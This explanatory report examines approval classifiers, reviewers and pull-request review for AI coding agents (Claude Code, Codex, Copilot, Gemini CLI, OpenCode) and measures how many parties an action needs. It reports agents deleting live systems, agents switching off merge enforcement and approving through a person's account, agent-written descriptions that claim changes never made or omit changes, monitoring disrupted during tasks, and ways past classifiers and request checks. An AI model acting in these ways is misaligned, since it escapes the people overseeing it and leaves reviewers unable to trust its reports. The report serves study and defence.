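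The held-out attacks make this better evidence than a retest on attacks Anthropic already knew. The main change was to give the classifier more facts about the environment, but still none of the agent's prose. For example, the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. An agent might have offered the same facts in its own defence, but these come from a source its prose cannot influence. They restore some of the context the classifier lost when Anthropic withheld tool results.

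Anthropic says Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in normal use.

### Tests and criticism from outside Anthropic

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the extent or risk of the action is not. Claude Code's agent responded with 253 state-changing actions, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones. The researchers attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not regard the two figures as contradictory.

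Part of the failure came from the tiers, because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. Anthropic assumes that users can review such edits later, but on tasks like managing servers, editing a file can have the same effect as a dangerous command.

The other 160 actions reached the classifier, which let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones and 68.1% of the harmless ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an action was safe. The test was deliberately hard and used a version from the spring, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But the test focused on cases where authorization was unclear, and such cases accounted for most of the misses that Anthropic had examined.

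Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the models' own resistance provided nearly all of the protection in this test and left the classifier very little to stop.

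*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that gets past auto mode, which Johann Rehberger reported weeks after the mode became the default. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time. A set of 72 scenarios can show that the attacks in it fail, but someone may always find another that works.

In March, Willison objected to any AI-based protection against planted instructions because its verdicts can vary from one occasion to the next. He later softened this view in part. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed out that the classifier had allowed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. thezvi took a milder view in April,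 writing in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that auto mode is not entirely safe but is much safer than skipping permission checks.

Because the classifier is a Claude model, it may miss the same dangers the agent misses, or judge an action leniently because the action resembles its own work (self-attribution bias).

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own experiment gives some reason to doubt this advice, since testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The advice makes sense if people review more carefully when they have few decisions to make and personally have something to lose, but the experiment did not test that. Some organisations also treat messages to other people as high-stakes. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve emails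 or Slack messages, because he does not want Claude to act for him in conversations with others.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives much the same reasons as Anthropic. Users had tired of approval requests and had turned off the sandbox or written overly broad rules. One settings file let Codex start a second Codex with no restrictions. In July, an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2026) said that a new model's unexpected file deletions had mostly happened when users ran Codex with full access and without the sandbox or Auto-review.

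Auto-review applies only when the agent asks to do something outside its sandbox. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate Codex agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the original agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times, compared with the 720 times Codex would have asked without Auto-review.

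Unlike Claude Code's approver, OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's arguments. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, documentation from May 2026, the reviewer receives the agent's visible updates to the user and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions not covered by the first two tiers | Requests to go beyond the sandbox and other actions that need approval |
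| The agent's explanations | Removed | Included if the user could read them |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| Other facts | Repository status and whether a destination is public | The reviewer can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does |
| Repeated refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session return decisions to the user | Three in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's turn |
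| Default | On | Off; the user approves |

In the example of the 38 duplicate records, OpenAI's reviewer could have read the search results and perhaps checked the numbers in the database. But it also reads whatever the agent has told the user about them. The ability to look things up is the more valuable part of this design because it gives the reviewer evidence beyond the agent's own account, just as a telephone call to the other bank was worth more than another explanation from Kerviel.

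Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to try to make the agent run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. Across all attack categories, including deleting or tampering with data, the denial rate for attacks falls to 90.2%, which they attribute mainly to cases that were not serious enough to deny. OpenAI generated its test cases, while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions, so comparing the 90.3% with Anthropic's 83% does not show which approver is better.

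Trajectory Labs' test also can't isolate the effect of letting the reviewer read the agent's prose, because it compared whole products. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on. The drop, more than two thirds, was much larger in absolute terms than auto mode could have achieved with Claude models that already resisted nearly every attack. Anthropic paid for the test and noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review a week before the results appeared.

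OpenAI says Auto-review changes who reviews an action but grants no new permissions, since actions need approval in the same circumstances as before. A user can ask for one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may refuse it again. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also say it does not protect against a scheming model, which could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it.

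OpenAI has kept changing the system. The reviewer originally ran on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI withdrew from Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes in November to how Codex selects its reviewer and how much of certain tool results the reviewer can read. A release earlier that month documented rules that require fresh approval from a person for particular commands. A company could use such a rule to have a person decide whether the agent may change the production database, for instance, while leaving routine requests to the reviewer.

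In October OpenAI also revised a review check, possibly Auto-review, for its coding agents after two internal tasks exposed ways to disrupt the monitoring of agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that neither run stopped automatically, and that a security researcher warned that monitoring is unreliable if the monitored agent can turn it off.

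## Pull requests approved from descriptions the agent wrote

Claude Code lets its agent edit project files without asking because somebody can review the edits later. On many software teams, that review happens in a pull request, a proposal to add changes to the team's shared code. A pull request has a title, a description and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Reviewers comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it. Someone then merges it, making the changes part of the main version.

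Merging a pull request is a permission grant because the merged code runs with the permissions of the program it joins. Suppose the agent in the opening example never gets write access to the customer database, but opens a pull request that adds a nightly clean-up job to the company's billing program, which can write to the database. After the merge, the agent's code can delete customer records every night, although nobody has given the agent itself new permissions.

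Proposed code can gain permissions even before it is merged. GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, can run tests and other automated workflows on a pull request, and some of these workflows have access to passwords. When GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, proposes a change, the workflows run by default only after a person approves them. GitHub warns that without this step, unreviewed code could gain write access to the repository.

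The agent usually writes the description as well as the code. According to GitHub's *Application card*, when Copilot's agent finishes its first run, it updates the description with the changes it made. The reviewer can check the description against the diff, but a diff can run to thousands of lines, and a reviewer short of time will use the description to decide which lines to read.

### How often the description and the code disagree

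Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 closed pull requests that five coding agents had produced in popular public projects. They gave each request a score from 0 to 1 for how well its description matched its code:

s = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

The length term measures whether the description's length fits the amount of code changed. The files term measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests. The task term measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

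Suppose an agent writes that it fixed a bug and added tests, but it changed no test file. If the pull request gets full marks for length and task but none for files, it scores 0.6 and counts as a serious mismatch. If the agent had added a test file that tests nothing, the request could have scored 1.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand to set the threshold and check the score. In this sample, 74% of the requests the score flagged were mismatched, but it flagged only 55% of the mismatched requests. Using a language model to compare the description with the code worked much worse. The model flagged 60% of all the requests in the study, and only about 8% of those it flagged in the hand-labelled sample were mismatched.

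The researchers then labelled another 374 flagged requests, bringing the total to 974, of which 432 had partial or serious mismatches. In 45.4% of the 432, the agent had described changes it never made. In another 22.0% it had left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it had written only placeholder or boilerplate text. Omissions may be more dangerous for a permission grant. A reviewer who checks each claim against the diff will notice that a promised test is missing, but a change the agent did not mention leaves the reviewer no claim to check.

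Across the whole set, the score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. Maintainers merged 28.3% of these and 80.0% of the rest.

| Agent | Requests with a serious mismatch | Share of those merged | Share of other requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
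| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot accounts for much of the gap in merge rates. It produced 58% of the mismatched requests and 11% of the others, and maintainers merged eight of its 234 mismatched requests. Excluding Copilot's requests, the merge rates are about 62% for mismatched requests and 82% for the rest.

Many of Copilot's mismatches were probably unfinished jobs. Copilot opens a draft pull request before it has done the work, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If the agent stops partway, the description may list changes that don't exist, and the request goes unmerged even though no reviewer has caught a false claim. Mismatched requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than others, which fits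 this explanation better than one in which reviewers disputed the agent's claims.

The link between bad descriptions and lower merge rates is therefore a correlation. An agent that fails at a task may produce both a bad description and bad code, and maintainers may reject the request because of the code. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the number of files, the type of task and the agent, but they had no measure of code quality.

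The evidence that mismatched requests take longer to merge is weaker. They took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the rest, but only 115 of them were merged. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of those and implies that they averaged about 34 hours, so three very slow requests seem to account for much of the difference. Codex's mismatched requests took 38.6 hours, compared with 5.7 for its others. Copilot's and Devin's mismatched requests merged faster than their others, but there were so few of these that chance could explain the difference.

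These figures don't measure how many false descriptions reviewers believed. The reviewers of the 115 merged requests may have trusted a false description, or they may have read the code, noticed the mismatch and merged the request because the code was good. The score also misses the most convincing false descriptions, since a plausible account of the right length that mentions the right kinds of file will pass. If the error rates from the hand-labelled sample applied to the whole set, about 250 seriously mismatched requests would have gone unflagged. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover every agent, type of task and range of scores. An experiment could measure belief directly by randomly giving reviewers a true or false description of the same code and comparing how often they approved it.

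### Well-structured descriptions and fast merges

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by the same five agents. It found that reviewers responded faster to requests with better-structured descriptions, and that these requests closed sooner. The comparison was between agents, so it rests on only five writing styles. Codex, the only agent that often used headings and lists, had the highest merge rate (82.6%) and the shortest median time from opening to merge or closure (0.02 hours). Copilot's merge rate was 43.0% and its median time was 13 hours. But Cursor, which wrote mostly plain text, came second on both measures.

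A median of 0.02 hours is just over a minute, which leaves no time for a serious review after the request opens. The account that opened the request may partly explain the speed. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex and Claude Code use the developer's. A developer using Codex may have read the code, or decided not to, before opening the request. Watanabe and colleagues also point out that the faster requests may have contained easier changes or better code. They did not check whether the descriptions were true, so a clear but false one would have counted as well structured.

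Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the account that submitted the request also merged it in 77.51% of merged agent requests, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones. They suggest that projects require approval from a third party. But some agent requests are submitted from the account of a developer who used Codex, so the 77.51% includes people checking an agent's work. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) classifies the approver as an agent in only 54 merged requests (0.24%), and in 33 of those a person had finished reviewing before a bot carried out the merge.

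Public records contain little about what reviewers read. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests. In 288 of them (79.1%), there was no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. A reviewer who read every line and found nothing wrong would leave the same record as one who read only the description. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 8% of the agent pull requests with a recorded review had comments only from people. About 58% had comments only from other agents, though a person may have looked at those without commenting.

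### GitHub's rule on who may approve Copilot's work

Many teams require at least one person other than the author to approve a pull request before it is merged. Copilot's agent opens pull requests under its own account, so without a further rule, the developer who assigned the task could give that approval.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, your approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. In a May 2026 version of the documentation, the rule applies to the person who asked Copilot to create the request, who can approve it without the approval counting. In July 2025, while the agent was still in preview, GitHub did not let the person who assigned the task approve the request at all. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the rule is meant to ensure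 an independent review before the merge. It has no effect in repositories that require no approvals.

Suppose a developer, Maya, assigns a task to an agent in a repository that requires one approval.

| Arrangement | Account recorded as the author | Does Maya's approval count? | Does a second person have to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's agent, without the rule | Copilot | Yes | No |
| Copilot's agent, with the rule | Copilot | No | Yes |
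| An agent that uses Maya's account | Maya | No | Yes |

Without the rule, Maya is still an independent check on the agent because she didn't write the code, but nobody checks Maya. She could ask the agent for a change that her colleagues would reject and then approve it herself. If she had typed the same code by hand, she would have needed a colleague's approval, so the agent gives her a way around that requirement.

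Under the rule, her colleague Omar has to approve. He can refuse a change that Maya should not have requested, but he knows less than she does about what she asked for, and he starts from a description that Copilot wrote. The rule gives him no new evidence. If Maya works alone, she has to find an outside reviewer or drop the requirement.

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's separate code reviewer give approvals that count toward the requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The approvals announcement makes no exception for that agent's work, so a repository with both features on might merge Copilot's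 change on Copilot's approval. Whether a model can judge its own code fairly is a separate question, and GitHub advises teams to use the reviewer to supplement human review, not replace it.

The requester can also influence this reviewer. Claude Code withholds the agent's prose from its approver, but GitHub gives Copilot's reviewer the title and description along with the diff. The reviewer also takes its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, not from the main version, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. As a result, an agent that edits the instruction files can change how the reviewer judges the rest of its request. Administrators could reduce this risk by excluding the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

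### The Kiro incident at Amazon

An agent that can change a live system directly may never need to open a pull request. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

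Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that the disruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the disruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this incident had affected AWS was entirely false.

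Both accounts of the December incident describe an engineer with too much access and an agent that used it, but they disagree about the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but its answer does not explain why nobody else had to approve the deletion. Afterwards, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, whether or not AI is involved. In March, Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

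### Agents that inherit a person's permissions

The k-user condition helps to explain what went wrong. If an agent inherits an engineer's permissions, then

perms(engineer) ∪ perms(agent) = perms(engineer)

so the agent adds nothing that the engineer lacked. If the engineer needs a colleague to change production, so does the agent. Inheritance alone does not remove the colleague's review. The review disappears when the engineer's role already allows the whole operation, because the agent can then complete it with one command and the system has no reason to ask anyone else.

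A role with too much access may do no harm for years if the engineers who hold it still ask a colleague before making risky changes. Some may not know they could skip that step. An agent doesn't have this habit unless somebody builds it in, and it may use any permission that helps it finish the task. Amazon's comparison with a manual action leaves out this difference.

Kiro's default request for authorisation would not have restored the missing review either, because it goes to the person using the tool and not to a colleague. In this case, that person was the engineer with too much access. The request gives the user a chance to stop a mistake, but users approve most such requests, including many dangerous ones.

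People who work alone face the same problem even when no role is misconfigured. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the tools misidentified which systems were real, and the agent deleted the live site and a database holding several years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He later wrote that he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

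An agent can also inherit a person's permission to approve pull requests. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji was the technical lead and ran many Claude Code sessions through a personal GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, all 263 non-bot merges into the main version had an approval from someone other than the author. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

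Some of those approvals relayed decisions Manji had made, and others relied on an agent's own assessment. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which. GitHub's rule about Copilot could not have helped, because colleagues made the requests and the approvals came from a person's account. At Bashi AI, a single person might have made every decision, even though the record had two names.

Manji's account could also administer the repository's protections, so the agents inherited that permission. In the days before 3 October, while the team was dealing with a security problem, agents switched off enforcement around individual merges. Manji found these merges by checking GitHub's records to see whether the exact version of the code in each merge had an approval and a passing test beforehand. This is one company's account of itself, but the evidence is unusually good because Manji had the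 agents' transcripts as well as the public record, and published findings that reflect badly on the team's own controls.

Giving the agent a separate identity prevents much of this. Copilot's agent has its own account and can push changes only to its own branch, not to the main version. Its commits name Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. If a company gave an agent like Kiro its own identity, without permission to delete production systems, a mistake in an engineer's permissions would not pass to the agent. However, the company would have to maintain another set of permissions, and the agent would stop and ask more often.

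Manji recommends keeping agents' credentials away from the controls that apply to those agents, and recording who made a decision separately from whose account submitted it. Neither measure improves the reviewer's evidence. The two engineers who reviewed code at Bashi AI said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff.

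## How many parties an action needs in Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI

Bashi AI required a second person to approve each merge, but agents working through Manji's account could switch off enforcement of that rule. An action can therefore need fewer parties than the rules require. AuthorityLens, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, measures how many parties an action actually needs in a working system. They applied it to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

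The k-user condition starts from a list of permissions. This works badly for a coding agent, because a single permission to run shell commands can let it read files, change databases, install software and deploy applications. AuthorityLens starts from an outcome, such as the deletion of a particular file, and looks for the groups of parties (people or models) that can cause it.

### Minimal sufficient coalitions

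Chen and colleagues explain the idea with three versions of a bank that has to compensate a client. In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so the client gets nothing. In bank B, the handler can pay the client directly. In bank C, the handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one.

A group of parties is sufficient if the system's rules let it bring about the outcome without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if it would stop being sufficient on losing any one member. In bank B, the handler and a colleague are sufficient together, but they are not a minimal coalition because the handler can pay alone. Write M(x) for the set of minimal sufficient coalitions for the payment x. Then

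M_A(x) = ∅

M_B(x) = {{handler}}

M_C(x) = {{handler, reviewer}}

If the handler in bank C still has an old login that works on the payment system, M_C(x) becomes {{handler}}. The bank still has a reviewer, a request form and a record of approved payments, but the handler no longer needs the reviewer.

Agent systems also change while they run, because agents start other agents. Chen and colleagues therefore consider every state that the settings allow. If one party can bring about the outcome alone in even one of those states, they count the settings as requiring only one party, however rarely that state occurs.

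### The three measures

Let X be the full list of outcomes and R the outcomes on it that at least one coalition can bring about. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x. System Authority is the share of the list that the system can bring about:

v = |R| / |X|

Authority Separation is the average number of parties those outcomes need:

m̄ = (1 / |R|) × Σ m(x), summed over x in R

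Principal Authority measures how much a single party p can do. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p. Then

a(p) = (1 / |X|) × Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over x in X

A party scores 1 if it can bring about an outcome alone, 1/2 if it needs one other party, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot help. It gets no credit for joining a group that could succeed without it.

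If the payment is the only outcome on the list, the three banks score as follows.

| Bank | System Authority | Authority Separation | Handler's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no payment access | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No reviewer |
| B: handler pays directly | 1 | 1 | 1 | No reviewer |
| C: reviewer must approve | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Codex gives a larger example. In its Ask mode, the user approves requests to go beyond the sandbox. Out of 599 outcomes, the agent can bring about 318 alone and 279 with the user, so its score is

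(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

The user takes part only in the 279 outcomes that need two parties, which gives (279/2) / 599 = 0.233. The average number of parties is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467. The divisor here is 597 because Codex cannot bring about the other two of the 599 outcomes in this mode.

### Results for 13 configurations

The list of 599 outcomes covers files, running programs, networks, user accounts, software delivery, databases and business records. Each entry defines what counts as success. For example, a deployment counts only if the running application changes, and replacing a password or key counts only if the new one works and the old one doesn't.

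Chen and colleagues inspected each product's source code and tested operations in simulated environments with synthetic data. They supplied the approvals themselves, so their results show when approval is needed, not how often a reviewer would give it. They could have missed ways to bring about an outcome, so more outcomes may be possible than they found, and some may need fewer parties than they reported.

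| Configuration | One party suffices | Two parties needed | Three parties needed | Not possible | Average parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Auto-review | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
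| Default with model reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Auto-edit with model reviewer | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Yolo with model reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Plan with model reviewer | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

In Codex, switching from Ask to Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597 already possible. One changes a password in a session that is already open, and the other activates a group membership in one. Neither is possible in Ask mode because approval can let a new process run outside the sandbox but cannot lift the restrictions on a process that is already running. The switch has a larger effect on what the agent can do alone, which rises from 53% of the outcomes to 100%.

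Chen and colleagues conclude that Full Access concentrates authority more than it expands it. This is true if the user would have approved every request. For a user who would have refused some, Full Access expands the agent's reach, because the agent can now take 281 more actions without anyone's consent.

OpenCode's default mode is Build. Its other main mode, Plan, is for exploring a project without editing its normal files, according to OpenCode's *Agents*. But the two modes were identical on every outcome, and neither needed the user for any of them. Plan removes the agent's ordinary editing tool but still lets it run shell commands, which can also change files.

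Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, and its restriction had a large effect. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) presented it as a read-only mode that limits the agent to some of its tools. The shell is excluded, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A user who moved from one product to the other and assumed "Plan" meant the same thing in both would be badly misled about what the agent could do.

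Leaving Gemini's Plan mode is a permission grant, and the user decides whether to make it based on a plan the agent wrote. According to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*, the agent asks the user to approve its plan, and approval switches the program to Default or Auto-edit, whichever the user has chosen. Switching to Auto-edit raises the number of outcomes the agent can bring about alone from 69 to 170, and the agent can ask for another 382.

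Gemini's optional model reviewer is based on Conseca, the system in which a model writes rules for each task. The reviewer counts as a party to every outcome except the 11 that Gemini CLI completes before the review stage. In the three modes with 552 possible outcomes, it raises the average number of parties by 541/552, or 0.98, and everything that was possible without it remains possible.

The averages count people and models alike. Yolo, the mode that skips nearly all confirmations, needs an average of 1.993 parties with the model reviewer on, while Default needs 1.857 without it. By this measure Yolo with the reviewer has slightly more separation, but it needs the user for only 7 outcomes, compared with 473 in Default. The scores for individual parties reflect this difference, with the user's falling from 0.395 in Default to 0.004 in Yolo.

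All 599 outcomes also count equally, so finding out which folder a program is running in has the same weight as reading a stored password. A company that wants to assess its own risks would have to assign its own weights, which the method allows.

### Replication and separation

A Codex agent can start other agents to share its work. In Ask mode, each eligible new agent inherits the first agent's permissions and has the same score, 0.764. The first agent's score stays the same however many others it starts. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication because each new agent is another party that can do what the first already could. In authority separation, by contrast, the outcome cannot happen unless the new party takes part.

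| Arrangement for one outcome | Minimal coalitions | Scores | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | {agent} | Agent 1 | 1 |
| An agent and a copy with the same permissions | {agent}, {copy} | Agent 1, copy 1 | 1 |
| An agent and a required reviewer | {agent, reviewer} | Agent 1/2, reviewer 1/2 | 2 |

(This is why the scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. The Shapley value, a standard way of sharing credit among the players in a game, does divide a fixed total. It would give each party half both for the agent with a copy and for the agent with a reviewer, which would hide the difference between them.)

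Suppose the agent in the opening example now has write access to the customer database and starts a second agent to remove duplicate records. If both agents have the same access, either could delete the records alone, so their duties are not really divided, even though the log shows that one planned the job and the other carried it out. Chen and colleagues do not count the first agent as a party to the deletion merely because it started the second.

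Copies can even add to the risk. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deleting a table this month, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The nine extra agents raised the risk nearly tenfold. If every deletion needed a reviewer who caught half of these mistakes, the risk would fall by half, to about 4.9%.

An agent can have the same authority as the main agent even if its role is different. In OpenCode, every kind of agent that the main agent could start, including Explore, whose job is to search and read code, could bring about all 537 outcomes alone. In Gemini CLI, a general-purpose helper matched the main agent wherever it was available. A helper that investigates code could bring about only 69 outcomes, all of them reads, and one that looks up documentation could bring about none.

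A new agent can also have permissions that the agent starting it lacks. In July 2026 OpenCode stated that a child agent uses its own configured permissions, not a restricted copy of its parent's. A parent with broad access can therefore usefully hand work to a child with very little access, but an administrator who wants to restrict a parent also has to restrict which agents it may start.

Codex's model reviewer combines replication and separation. The agent needs it for 279 outcomes, but the reviewer can also run commands to inspect things for itself, and Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes it could bring about alone. Its score is therefore

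(279/2 + 134) / 599 = 0.457

Most of the 134 actions only read information. But 27 change something, such as the state of an open terminal, even though the reviewer's permission profile is read-only, because the profile restricts access to files and does not cover everything else the reviewer can reach. The main agent could already do all 134 by itself, so the review of the 279 is no weaker, but the company now has to watch two agents instead of one.

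### Checking requests and limiting reach

The three products differ largely because they use different kinds of control. OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers, a sandbox mode that sets what Codex can technically do and an approval policy that sets when it must ask for approval.

Claude Code, which Chen and colleagues did not test, has a similar split between file tools and shell commands. In manual mode, the agent asks before its file tools write outside the folder where it started. But Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a permission prompt, so a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The user has to turn on sandboxing to limit the command itself.

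Chen and colleagues tested the difference with eight outcomes that involved deleting files. Five concerned files inside the agent's workspace and three concerned files outside it. Codex and OpenCode check some deletion requests before running them.

| Location of the files | Codex, Ask or Auto-review | Codex, Full Access | OpenCode, Build or Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the workspace (5 outcomes) | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone |
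| Outside the workspace (3 outcomes) | Agent and reviewer | Agent alone | Agent alone |

Only Codex's sandbox made a second party necessary. A request check has to identify dangerous requests by their form, but requests in many forms can have the same effect. A sandbox limits which files a running command can change, whatever the form of the request. Chen and colleagues privately reported the weaknesses in the request checks to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September 2026.

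A control raises the number of parties an outcome needs only if it covers every way to bring about that outcome with fewer parties. If an agent has five ways to delete a file and four of them need approval, m(x) is still 1. The company in the opening example could require approval whenever its agent issues a command that looks like a deletion. Or it could give the agent a read-only database login, so that no command sent through that login can delete a record, however the agent writes it.

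Request checks can still be useful. AuthorityLens measures what is possible, but an agent that makes an honest mistake will usually send the ordinary form of the command and trigger the prompt. OpenCode's *Security*, in a copy kept by a fork of the project, describes the permission prompts as a way to keep users aware of what the agent is doing, and advises users who need isolation to run the program in a container. A check that misses some requests may be good enough for keeping users aware.

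Such a check is less reliable with an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent optimized to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. It may try another method without intending to deceive, and that method may not trigger the check.

Limits on reach block harmless actions along with harmful ones, so the user or a reviewer has to make exceptions. They also allow actions inside the boundary that the user didn't want. In Ask mode, for example, Codex can delete a folder of unfinished work in the user's project without anyone else's approval, because the project is inside the workspace. Preventing that loss takes a narrower workspace, a backup or review by someone who understands the task.

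### Results tied to particular versions

Chen and colleagues tested specific versions of the three products, whose source code they obtained in August 2026, so the results may not hold for later versions. For example, OpenCode's July documentation, which covers version 2, stated that the agent would ask before using files outside the workspace, but the current documentation states that OpenCode allows this unless the user adds a rule. The July documentation also lists only reading, searching and web tools for Explore, which could run shell commands in the version that Chen and colleagues tested.

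Google had begun to replace Gemini CLI before the tests. Antigravity CLI replaced it on 18 June 2026 for unpaid users and Google One subscribers. Organisations with enterprise licences and customers with paid API keys kept access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). The results for Gemini CLI therefore concern a product that many individual users can no longer use.

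A company could deal with this by repeating the measurement after each update, at least for the few of the 599 outcomes it cares about most. For example, if it wants every deletion from its customer database to require two parties, it can look for a way for one party to delete a test record alone.

### What counting parties leaves out

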